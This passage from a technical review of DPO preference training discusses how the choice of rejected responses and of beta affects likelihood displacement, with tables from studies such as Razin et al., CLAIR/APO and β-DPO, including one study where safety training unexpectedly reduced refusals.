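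### Unlikely captions as rejected responses

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, apply the same idea to a model that describes images. They attribute unstable training to "easy negatives", rejected responses with a low average log-probability per token. DPO already lowers the weight of a pair as its margin grows, but they argue that it does so too slowly. For example, when the implicit rewards give the chosen response an 80% chance of being preferred, the pair still has a weight of 0.2.

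Their method, cooling-weighted DPO, multiplies the log-ratio of the rejected response by an extra factor:

w = σ((ℓ − ℓ_floor) / τ)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token, ℓ_floor is a threshold and τ sets how gradual the change is. By default the threshold is −3 and τ is 1. In the earlier example about the seasons, the model's usual mistake had an average of −0.6, which gives a factor of 0.92. The gibberish had an average of −7, which gives 0.02. When the factor is close to zero, the loss depends almost entirely on the chosen response, and training on that pair resembles SFT.

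Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the 72-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL, using a standard set of captioned photographs. People wrote the chosen captions. In the main experiment, a GPT-4 model made small changes to each chosen caption to produce the rejected one. In a second experiment, the captioning model itself generated the rejected captions using beam search, which looks for the most probable outputs. The table gives two measures of overlap with human captions.

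| Training | Rejected captions | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | None | 35.6 | 136.8 |
| DPO | Edited by GPT-4 | 33.8 | 137.2 |
| DPO | The model's own | 32.5 | 135.5 |
| Cooling-weighted | Edited by GPT-4 | 39.6 | 142.6 |
| Cooling-weighted | The model's own | 38.1 | 140.8 |

Ordinary DPO lowered BLEU-4 in both cases, and lowered it more with the model's own captions. This fits poorly with the claim that unlikely rejected responses are the problem. Zhang and colleagues suggest that beam search produces simple or repetitive captions, and so more easy negatives. But they define an easy negative by its low log-probability, and beam search selects for high log-probability.

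False negatives are a more plausible explanation. The researchers picked one of five beam-search captions at random and rejected it unless it was identical to the human one, without checking whether it was wrong. A good captioning model will often describe the photograph correctly in different words, and training then pushes the model away from a good caption it was likely to write.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give a clearer view of what helped.

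| Version | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 39.6 | 142.6 |
| Constant factor in place of the cooling weight | 39.2 | 141.5 |
| Extremely unlikely rejected captions left in | 36.1 | 137.4 |
| Ordinary SFT in the first stage | 35.8 | 138.9 |

Replacing the cooling weight with a constant lowered BLEU-4 by only 0.4 points, although the paper's abstract calls the weight the main source of the gains. Filtering out the most improbable rejected captions raised BLEU-4 by 3.5 points, which is the paper's best evidence that such captions do harm.

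The modified SFT stage mattered about as much, but it is hard to say why. The text describes it as stopping rejected captions from becoming too improbable, which would make it similar to Ren's remedy, but the printed formula penalises the model when those captions are too probable.

### Sampling rejected responses during training

Ren cites experiments from 2024 in which on-policy versions of DPO often did better than off-policy ones. Ren attributes this to less squeezing, because sampled rejected responses are more likely under the model. Pan and colleagues analyse a version in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current policy writes a new rejected response at each step. They prove that when beta is small, this version is close to SFT on the chosen responses with a KL penalty.

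The proof rests on the same cancellation as in the four-token example, this time for whole responses. If the policy writes the rejected response, the average of its log-probability gradient is

Σ π(y | x) × ∇ log π(y | x) = Σ ∇π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = 0

because the probabilities always sum to 1. The weight of a pair, σ(−m), is approximately 1/2 − m/4 when the margin m is small. The constant part, 1/2, multiplies a rejected term that averages to zero, so only the push towards the chosen response is left. The part that depends on the margin pushes hardest against samples whose probability has risen most since training began. Averaged over samples, that push is the gradient of a KL penalty. Together they give

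∇loss ≈ (β/2) × ∇[SFT loss + (β/2) × KL(π ‖ π_ref)]

At a beta of 0.1, the coefficient of the penalty is 0.05. Unlike ordinary DPO, this version reacts when the policy drifts towards responses outside the dataset, because those responses appear among the samples.

The approximation is good for a margin of 1, where it gives a weight of 0.25 and the true weight is 0.27. It fails for large margins. At a margin of 3, it gives −0.25 instead of 0.05, and a negative weight would push the model in the wrong direction.

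Pan and colleagues compared the two kinds of training on the Tülu model. They used the best response to each UltraFeedback prompt as the chosen one and set beta to 0.1 for DPO. The next table also includes their ordinary DPO run, which used the same chosen responses but took its rejected responses from the worst tier.

| Test | SFT on chosen | DPO, newly sampled rejected | DPO, worst tier rejected |
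|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | 35.8 | 37.6 | 36.5 |
| IFEval | 74.1 | 74.5 | 77.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.1 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 61.6 | 62.0 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K | 79.5 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

The first two columns are close, as the theorem predicts. On AlpacaEval 2, all three methods score far above the starting 12.7. SFT uses no rejected responses, so most of that gain did not depend on them. The version with new samples still scored slightly higher than SFT on all five tests here, and on four of five with the smaller Open Assistant 2 dataset, so the rejected responses probably add a small benefit.

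The last column is harder to reconcile with the idea that on-policy rejected responses are better. The fixed responses from the worst tier gave higher scores on four of the five tests, by 3 to 4 points on three of them. This is probably because nobody selected the new samples for being bad. When training rejects whatever the model writes, good or bad, the effects of those rejections cancel out and carry almost no information about quality. The worst-tier responses are consistently poor, so the model can learn from them what to avoid even if it would not have written them.

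Pan and colleagues also replaced a small part of a fixed dataset with on-policy data. With the best responses as chosen and low-tier ones as rejected, replacing 10% of the pairs raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 34.5 to 39.4, and replacing 20% raised it to 39.2. The 10% mixture also raised the GSM8K score by 1.4 points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 1.9.

The gain of almost 5 points from a tenth of the data may not be due to the rejected responses. The main text describes the new samples as rejected responses, but the published algorithm can also use them as chosen responses. For each selected prompt, the model wrote eight responses and a reward model picked the best. If that response scored higher than the existing chosen response, it became the new chosen response and the old chosen response became the rejected one. Otherwise, it became the rejected response.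 Some of the gain could therefore come from better chosen responses, which had a much larger effect than rejected responses in the team's other experiments. The published score statistics don't show which caused the gain, because they are almost identical to those of the dataset before the replacement.

With poorer chosen responses, adding 10% on-policy data raised the win rate by only 1.9 points, from 25.8 to 27.7. The gain may be as small as 1.0 point, because 25.8 is the result for the low tier, while the average score listed for the chosen responses matches the medium tier, which reached 26.7 without any on-policy data. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data adds to the benefit of good chosen responses but does not compensate for bad ones. They kept the share of on-policy data small because other researchers had found that too much can make training unstable.

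### Errors that a checker can confirm

On-policy rejected responses are more informative when there is a way to check which samples are bad. The check can use known answers to mathematics problems, tests for programs, or correct transcripts of recordings. If it is reliable, a sample that fails is a mistake the model makes itself.

Selecting the failures also changes the calculation behind Pan and colleagues' theorem. If training pushes down only wrong responses, sampled from the policy, the average of their log-probability gradients is no longer zero. It becomes

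Σ over wrong y of [π(y | x) / P(wrong)] × ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ log P(wrong)

where P(wrong) is the total probability of a wrong response. With equal weights, the updates therefore directly lower the chance that the model is wrong. This applies even to long responses that the model will never write again word for word.

The four-token example shows how much the choice of rejected response matters. Suppose B is the right answer, A is the model's usual mistake, and C and D are also wrong. In the earlier table, pushing down only D lowered the right answer from 20% to 14%, because most of the probability moved to the usual mistake. If training instead pushes down A, C and D in proportion to how often the model writes them, an average step of the same size raises the right answer to 26%.

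This argument for using an on-policy error rather than an arbitrary wrong answer holds only on average. A single sampled error can still be one of the rarer ones, and lowering its probability can make the model's usual mistake more likely. Drawing several failed samples for each prompt would bring the update closer to the average, but would take more computation.

Cai and colleagues' coding experiment and *From Oracle to Noisy Context* both used the model's own errors as rejected responses. In the coding experiment, the chosen solutions still became less likely, so using such errors does not prevent likelihood displacement.

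DPO also makes rejected samples taken before training less likely, though not necessarily by much. In the coding experiment, the average log-ratio of the rejected programs was −16.3 at the end. Spread evenly over a 200-token program, that lowers each token's probability by about 8%, so the model would still often make most of the same choices. Over many epochs the change would be larger, and a developer could sample and check a new set of errors partway through.

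Wrong answers can come from a model other than the one being trained. Xu and colleagues took their incorrect mathematics solutions from a stronger model, and one of their runs collapsed. Squeezing could explain the collapse, but the steps may simply have been too large, since a lower learning rate prevented the collapse with the same pairs.

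## Rejected responses that closely resemble the chosen one

The squeezing effect depends on how unlikely the rejected response is. Lowering the probability of a rejected response can also lower that of a similar chosen response, because the same weights produce both. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this similarity as a cause of likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses become less likely even as the loss falls.

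Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the lost probability. Razin and colleagues call it benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. For a model trained to answer "No", a shift to "no" changes little, but a shift to "Yes" reverses the meaning. They also say that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics, where few responses are correct. That claim is probably too strong for long solutions, which can be worded in many ways. In coding, Cai and colleagues found almost no link between displacement and improvement.

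### Training on one prompt and one token

Researchers had blamed displacement on large datasets, long responses or models with too little capacity. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train each model on a single prompt whose chosen and rejected responses were one token each. The prompt was a question about whether the model would say a given statement. They first ran SFT on 1,000 such prompts, then 100 steps of DPO on the single prompt with beta at 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts and dropped runs in which the loss rose at any step.

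The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs.

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 |

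The higher figure can be a peak reached during training rather than the starting probability. By the fifth step, Llama's probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.53 on average, so it started at 0.47 or lower. It climbed to 0.99 and then dropped to 0.03. Nearly all the lost probability went to lower-case "yes", with or without a leading space, so the largest fall in the table was benign. In four of the six cases, the chosen token's average probability was higher at the end than at the start.

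The clearest harmful case is OLMo trained to prefer "No" over "Never". After five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by an average of 0.40, and "Yes" was among the three tokens whose probability rose most in all eight stable runs. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to variants of "no". In the two larger models, tokens that differed in meaning from the chosen one rose sharply in only a few runs. Training on a single pair can therefore cause harmful displacement, but here the harm was brief and mostly confined to the smallest model.

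### Why the probability can go to an opposite answer

To predict the next token, a language model turns the prompt and the text so far into a hidden vector h. Each token z in the vocabulary has its own vector w_z, and its logit is the dot product w_z · h.

For a pair of single tokens, the softmax's denominator is the same for both and cancels, leaving

log π(chosen) − log π(rejected) = (w_c − w_r) · h

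DPO increases this difference. The direction in which h must move to increase it fastest is w_c − w_r. If h moves a distance proportional to η in that direction, the logit of any token z changes by

η × w_z · (w_c − w_r)

This applies to every token in the vocabulary, including those not in the pair. If w_c and w_r are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of the chosen token.

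An invented example with two-number vectors shows the effect. The first number stands roughly for disagreement and the second for mildness. "No" has the vector (1, 0), "Never" has (2, −1) and "Yes" has (−1, 0.5). The hidden vector starts at (1, 2), and the token vectors stay fixed. The last two columns show the results of two updates that each widen the gap between chosen and rejected by 1 nat.

| Token | Before | "No" chosen over "Never" | "No" chosen over "Yes" |
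|---|---|---|---|
| No | 57.6% | 41.3% | 55.6% |
| Never | 21.2% | 5.6% | 36.8% |
| Yes | 21.2% | 53.1% | 7.5% |

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which means less disagreement and more mildness. Moving h in that direction lowers the logit of "No" and raises that of "Yes". The loss falls because "Never" lost more than "No" did, but the model now usually gives the opposite answer. If "Yes" is the rejected token instead, "No" also loses a little probability, but that probability goes to "Never", so the displacement is benign.

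In the real models, Razin and colleagues split w_c − w_r into a part parallel to the chosen token's vector and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was longer in all six cases. For Gemma with "No" over "Never", the parallel part had length 0.16 and the perpendicular part 3.14, so the difference was almost perpendicular to the vector for "No". Yet that case had one of the smallest falls in the table, so this geometry alone does not predict how large the displacement will be.

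Training also changes the token vectors, which favours the chosen token. Razin and colleagues prove that if h stays fixed and only the token vectors change, training on a single pair of tokens cannot lower the chosen token's probability. Ren's simplified model also keeps h fixed, so squeezing alone cannot explain the one-token results.

### A similarity score for whole responses

For longer responses, a more general condition is useful. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to

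‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

The chosen response loses probability when g_c · g_r is greater than ‖g_c‖². This requires the two gradients to point in similar directions and the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one. Under plain gradient descent, a pair with gradients of equal length therefore cannot lower the probability of its own chosen response, however similar the two responses are. If the rejected response is an exact copy of the chosen one, the gradients cancel and the pair produces no update.

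The rejected response's gradient may be larger because that response has more tokens, or because the chosen response already has a very high probability under the model. A token's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its probability approaches 1. This fits the one-token runs in which the chosen token's probability rose almost to 1 and then fell.

Computing two full gradients for every pair is expensive, so Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and H_r the same sum for the rejected response. Then

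CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

The score has the same form as the gradient condition, but with the sign reversed, so a higher score predicts more displacement. The full theory attaches a coefficient to each pair of tokens, and the score sets all of these to 1. On average, over 69% of the coefficients were positive. Computing the score requires the model to process each pair only once.

The score depends heavily on length. The next table shows how it changes with the number of tokens when the product of two hidden vectors averages 1 within the chosen response and 0.8 between the two responses. The length-normalised version uses the average hidden vector of each response instead of the sum.

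| Tokens in chosen | Tokens in rejected | CHES | Length-normalised CHES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 60 | −0.2 |
| 10 | 10 | −20 | −0.2 |
| 20 | 10 | −240 | −0.2 |

Razin and colleagues noticed the same pattern in real data. The rejected response was often longer than the chosen one in pairs with high scores, and often shorter in pairs with low scores.

They tested the score on 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback with OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, they ranked the pairs by CHES and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the lowest score, the highest and three points in between. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each subset for one epoch. In all three models, the chosen responses lost more probability the higher the subset's score, and in the lowest-scoring subsets they gained probability.

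Two other measures of similarity failed the same test. One was edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one response into the other, which Pal and colleagues had proposed in 2024 after experiments with nearly identical pairs. The other was the product of the two responses' final hidden vectors. When the researchers ranked the pairs by either measure, chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset. The results for CHES were similar on a second dataset and with the IPO loss.

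This is good evidence that CHES identifies the pairs responsible for displacement, at least early in training (512 pairs in batches of 32 give only 16 updates). The comparison did not include the simplest alternative, the difference in length between the two responses. Length affects the CHES score so much that this difference might predict displacement nearly as well.

### Training to refuse made models refuse less

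Razin and colleagues then looked for harmful displacement in a realistic task. They wanted to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, better at refusing unsafe requests. They took the prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and had about 370 for training after discarding a few and setting 15% aside for testing.

Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, it became the chosen response. If both were refusals, or neither was, a general reward model determined which was chosen. Both models already refused most of the requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

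One epoch of DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The drops on the test prompts were similar. For example, Llama had twice refused, in slightly different words, to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. After being trained to prefer one refusal to the other, it wrote the email.

Some of the pairs would lower the refusal rate even without displacement. In pairs with no refusal, the chosen response complied with an unsafe request, so training on it encouraged compliance. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained on each type of pair alone. The refusal rate also dropped when every pair consisted of two refusals, which only displacement or a similar side effect can explain.

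They compared three remedies. The first added a supervised term to the loss to directly raise the log-probability of the chosen response. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. The third used different pairs, each containing one response that people had labelled as a refusal and one they had labelled as compliance, with responses drawn from a range of models. The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability, in nats.

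| Training | Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Original pairs with a supervised term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| Least similar 5% of pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the supervised term |
| Human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering gave a better refusal rate than the supervised term, although the chosen responses still lost a great deal of probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals, because most of the pairs left after filtering contained a refusal and a compliant answer. The supervised term stopped the chosen responses from losing probability, but it also trained the model to imitate the compliant answers in pairs where neither response was a refusal, which may be why it did less well. A developer who tracked only the chosen log-probability would therefore have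 picked the supervised term, despite its worse refusal rate.

The filtered run differs from the original in training length as well as in how closely the rejected responses resemble the chosen ones. Five per cent of 370 pairs is about 18, which fit into a single batch, so one epoch would be one update instead of about 12. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked equally well, but that is still only two updates, and with more pairs the refusal rate dropped again. A run on a random 5% would show how much of the benefit came from training less. Shorter training could explain why the refusal rate didn't drop, but it is less likely to explain why the rate rose above its starting point.

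### The case for minimally different pairs

Razin and colleagues conclude that developers should choose pairs with clearly distinct responses, but D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, recommend pairs that differ as little as possible. Two independently written answers may differ in length, tone, layout and correctness, and the label does not specify which difference mattered. If one answer is instead a copy of the other with a single mistake corrected, the model has little else to learn from. An example is the pair of programs that both pick the maximum of a list and differ only in an extra zero.

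The CLAIR method starts with an answer from the model being trained. GPT-4-turbo then improves the answer while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. In one pair, the original answer gives the number of Paris restaurants in a table as two, and the revision corrects it to three.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues built four datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used them to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first contained the revisions. The second paired the model's own answers, ranked by GPT-4-turbo, and the third paired ranked answers from other models. The fourth paired a new GPT-4-turbo answer with Llama's own.

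They trained with DPO and with a loss of their own, APO-zero, which treats the two responses separately:

APO-zero loss = −σ(r_c) + σ(r_r)

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between r_c and r_r, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. For a given difference, APO-zero's loss is lowest when the chosen reward is as far above zero as the rejected one is below it, so it favours raising the chosen reward over letting both rewards fall. Beta was 0.1 for both losses.

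The next table gives the gain in percentage points on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure is for the best of 18 checkpoints. Word overlap is the number of tokens that the two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Pairs | Word overlap | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
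| Minimal revisions | 43% | 0.6 | 5.1 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| Model's own answers, ranked | 39% | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Other models' answers, ranked | 18% | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Fresh GPT-4-turbo answer chosen | 24% | −5.0 | −3.1 | −1.7 | −4.9 |

The most informative comparison is between minimal revisions and fresh GPT-4-turbo answers. In both datasets, GPT-4-turbo produced the chosen response and the model being trained wrote the rejected one. Training on the fresh answers made the model worse with either loss, while training on the revisions improved it. This supports the argument that irrelevant differences are harmful, although the model was also less likely to write anything like a fresh answer itself.

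The evidence that revisions are better than pairs made by ranking the model's own answers is weaker. The ranked pairs had almost as much word overlap, and with ordinary DPO they did better on the June version and about equally well on the August one. Revisions did better only with APO-zero, by 3 points on one version and 0.6 on the other. These results therefore give a developer who uses the standard sigmoid loss little reason to pay for revisions.

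DPO's training curves suggest why it gained less from the revisions. On held-out pairs, the implicit rewards first rose, much as they did with APO-zero, and then fell for the rest of the 18 epochs. The team also tried APO-down, a loss that deliberately lowers the probability of both responses and lowers the rejected one more. On the revisions, lowering the probability of good chosen responses was clearly harmful, and APO-down made the model worse by an average of 5.2 points on the June version and 3.6 on the August version.

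On the answers from other models, however, APO-down did better than DPO or APO-zero. Models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written about 80% of the chosen responses in that dataset. If the model being trained already writes better answers than the chosen ones, there is no reason to make the chosen ones more probable, and some displacement is desirable.

### When similar pairs help

The two responses in a revision pair share most of their wording but differ in the quality that the developer wants to improve. The responses in the refusal pairs were alike in that quality, because both refused. After the shared part cancelled, only a preference for one phrasing remained, which had nothing to do with safety. By D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' argument, those would be poor pairs, because they differ only in irrelevant ways.

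Close pairs should therefore help when the two responses differ in the behaviour the model should learn, the chosen response is better than what the model would normally write, and training keeps the chosen response's probability from falling far. Distinct pairs are safer when nobody has checked what separates the two responses. A simple safeguard for a refusal dataset is to discard any pair in which both responses refuse or both comply.

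A small reward gap is a poor substitute for such a check, because two answers can have equal ratings and hardly a word in common. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* attributes the harm from closely rated pairs to likelihood displacement. It trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, sorted by the gap between their ratings, and the results got worse as the gap shrank. But the training curves show only that the model learned the closely rated pairs more slowly and less accurately, which would also happen with noisy labels.

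### Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

A developer who cannot improve the pairs can still change the loss. The sigmoid loss is the same when the chosen and rejected responses have log-ratios of +2 and −8 as when they have log-ratios of −5 and −15. Each modified loss is lower in the first case.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the implicit margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than it was under the reference model. In the notation of *Rethinking DPO*, the loss is

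loss = −log σ(m − λ × max(0, −r_c))

where λ sets the size of the penalty. With beta at 0.1 and λ at 5, the pair with log-ratios of +2 and −8 keeps its loss of 0.31. The pair with −5 and −15 has a chosen implicit reward of −0.5, so its margin drops from 1.0 to −1.5 and its loss rises to 1.70. While the penalty is active, the chosen gradient counts 1 + λ times as much as the rejected one, so the condition for displacement becomes g_c · g_r > (1 + λ)‖g_c‖², which is much harder to meet.

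DPO-Positive's penalty drops to zero once the chosen response is back at its original probability. After that, training can again lower the loss by making only the rejected response less likely, and the freed probability can go to responses outside the pair. *Rethinking DPO* reports a toy test with four prompts in which DPO-Positive kept the probabilities of the chosen responses from falling but in one case hardly raised them, and some responses outside the data became more likely.

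A supervised term is simpler. It adds the SFT loss on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(m) − α × log π(y_c | x)

The coefficient α, which weights the supervised term, is hard to set. In the gradient, DPO multiplies the chosen response's term by β × σ(−m), which is 0.05 at the start of training when β is 0.1. With α at 1, the supervised term is 20 times as strong, so training is mostly SFT. The ratio grows as the margin m widens, because σ(−m) shrinks while α stays constant. When *Rethinking DPO* trained a small Qwen model with this setting for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback, the chosen responses approached a probability of 1 and the policy moved far from the reference model.

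The effect of a given α also depends on whether the code sums or averages the supervised term over tokens. For a 200-token response, an α of 1 on the average is equivalent to 0.005 on the sum. Copying α from a library that sums to one that averages can therefore turn a dominant term into a minor one.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes a third remedy, Bounded-DPO, which limits how much the rejected response can contribute to the margin. It replaces the policy's probability of the rejected response with a mixture:

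π_mix = λ × π(y_r | x) + (1 − λ) × π_ref(y_r | x)

This λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the penalty in DPO-Positive. With λ at 0.5, the mixture cannot fall below half the reference probability, even if the policy's probability for the rejected response drops to zero. The rejected response can therefore contribute at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, to the gap. A margin of 1 at a beta of 0.1 requires a gap of 10 nats, so at least 9.3 nats must come from the chosen response becoming more likely.

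The limit also restricts how far the probability of the chosen response can fall. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its original probability, which is half in this case. The proof covers training on only one pair. With thousands of pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, so individual chosen responses have no such guarantee.

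The drawback is that the model learns much less from the rejected response. With λ at 0.5, the rejected gradient has an extra factor of σ(log-ratio), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.007 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5 nats. For a 200-token response, a 5-nat drop lowers the probability by only 2.5% per token. In Cai and colleagues' coding experiment, ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of the rejected programs by 16 nats on average. Bounded-DPO would have almost stopped lowering it long before that, and from then on it would resemble SFT with a weight that shrinks as the margin grows.

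The next table compares the losses on instruction-following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K), using Qwen2.5 models.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO has the highest score in every column, but its lead over ordinary DPO is only 1.5 to 2.5 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, and with 541 prompts, an IFEval score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so the order of the methods could easily change in a repeat. The consistent advantage over DPO is mildly encouraging, but the results do not show which remedy is best. None of these tests measures harmful displacement like that found in the refusal experiment.

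Another approach uses the sigmoid loss on all but the difficult pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* first runs DPO on pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs (about 7,400 in UltraFeedback). Because SFT does not train the model to lower the probability of rejected responses, it avoids this form of displacement. However, it also discards the comparison, which makes sense only if the chosen response is worth imitating. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) instead uses ambiguous pairs as comparison signals about an underlying objective, without directly optimising a margin on them.

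Researchers are still working on displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with alternatives that prevent it. *ACPO* (2026) places asymmetric constraints on the chosen and rejected responses to counter it in models that handle both images and text.

### Whether a higher beta helps

Raising beta does not change the sign of ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r, so if a small step on a pair lowers the probability of the chosen response at a beta of 0.1, a small step from the same point also lowers it at a beta of 1. Beta does change how far apart the two log-ratios move before the pair loses its influence on training.

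Suppose that the chosen response loses half a nat of log-probability for every nat by which the gap widens, as it does when the log-ratios are −5 and −15. The weight of a pair drops to 0.05 at a margin of about 3. With a beta of 0.1, the pair reaches that margin at a gap of 30 nats, when the chosen response has lost 15. With a beta of 0.5, it reaches it at a gap of 6 nats, when the chosen response has lost 3. The higher beta reduces the displacement, but it also reduces the separation between the two responses. Stopping the low-beta run at a gap of 6 nats would have had the same effect on this pair.

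Beta also has little influence until the margins have grown. The refusal experiment lasted only about 12 updates, so a higher beta might not have helped.

There is little direct evidence of how beta affects such pairs, because Razin and colleagues kept it at 0.1 in all their DPO experiments. They tried higher coefficients with IPO in the one-token test, and the log-probabilities hardly changed. This fits IPO's fixed target gap, which shrinks from 50 nats at a coefficient of 0.01 to 5 nats at 0.1. A higher beta can therefore limit the damage from a pair of near-identical refusals, but it doesn't train the model to prefer refusing.

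## Choosing beta and rejected responses together

Most of the experiments so far varied either beta or the rejected responses and kept the other fixed. The two choices interact because DPO's ideal policy depends on the ratio of how often each response appears as chosen to how often it appears as rejected, raised to the power 1/beta. The rejected responses help determine that ratio, and beta determines how strongly it affects the policy.

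### Why the best beta depends on the pairs

Suppose the reference model writes two responses, A and B, equally often, and the chosen response is A 60% of the time. The rejected response is A 50% of the time in a dataset of close pairs and 10% of the time in a dataset of distant pairs. The table shows how often the ideal policy writes A, assuming chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently.

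| Beta | Close pairs | Distant pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | Almost 100% |

The distant pairs need a beta of about 0.64 to give the same policy as the close pairs at 0.1. If the best distance from the reference model is similar for both datasets, the close pairs should do best at a lower beta than the distant pairs do.

When two responses are close in quality, the label is more likely to be wrong, and a low beta lets the policy follow wrong labels further. A developer could therefore reasonably choose a higher beta for close pairs. The formula gives the policy's distance from the reference model for each combination of beta and rejected responses, but only an experiment can show which distance produces the best model.

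### The experiment with close and distant pairs

Wu and colleagues ran such an experiment for *β-DPO*, using Anthropic's dataset of about 170,000 dialogues with human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. They treated the original pairs as close. To make distant pairs, they kept each chosen response and replaced the rejected one with an answer from a fine-tuned Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. A third dataset was half close pairs and half distant pairs.

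Researchers trained Pythia models with 410 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters at several betas, for one epoch each on datasets of close pairs, distant pairs and a mixture of the two. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the dataset's chosen responses. On close pairs, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42% to 33%. On distant pairs, a higher beta tended to improve the win rate. Results on the mixed dataset showed no simple pattern.

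These results fit the prediction, but the two datasets differ in more than the quality of the rejected responses. People compared the original pairs, but nobody checked that the Pythia answers were worse. The distant pairs also pair one model's writing with another's, so the policy could learn to separate them by style alone. The Pythia answers were also much closer to what the policy would write than the original rejected responses were.

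That last difference could explain the result even if quality played no part. When the rejected responses come from the reference model, a beta of 1 makes the ideal policy imitate the chosen responses. For the largest policy, the rejected responses probably came from a model close to the reference model, because a fine-tuned model of the same size wrote them. A higher beta would then help by bringing training closer to plain imitation of good answers.

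A cleaner test would take every response from one model, vary only the reward gap, and repeat each run at several betas. Xiao and colleagues built suitable datasets, with rejected responses at six positions on the reward scale, but used a single beta for each model.

The Pythia models are also small and date from 2023. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models drift further during DPO on a summarisation task. The direction of the effect may carry over to current models, but the specific beta values probably do not.

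### Adjusting beta for each batch

Wu and colleagues responded by letting beta vary during training. For each pair i, they compute the implicit margin M_i at a base value β₀, normally 0.1. They then compare the batch's average margin with a running average M₀:

M₀ ← 0.9 × M₀ + 0.1 × mean(M)

β_batch = β₀ × [1 + α × (mean(M) − M₀)]

The coefficient α sets how strongly beta responds to the gap between a batch's average margin and the running average, and values between 0.6 and 1 worked best. If α is 0.6, the running average is 1.0 and a new batch has an average margin of 1.5, the running average moves to 1.05. The batch is 0.45 above that, so beta becomes 0.1 × (1 + 0.6 × 0.45), or 0.127. If the batch had an average margin of 0.5 instead, beta would be 0.073.

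Before computing beta, the method discards 20% of each batch. It samples the pairs to keep, without replacement, with probabilities proportional to

exp(−(M_i − M₀)² / (2σ²))

where σ is a running estimate of the margins' standard deviation. With M₀ and σ both at 1, a pair with a margin of 3 gets about 14% of the weight of an average pair, and one with a margin of −2 gets about 1%. The filter therefore tends to remove very easy pairs, which have little left to teach, and pairs that may have the wrong label.

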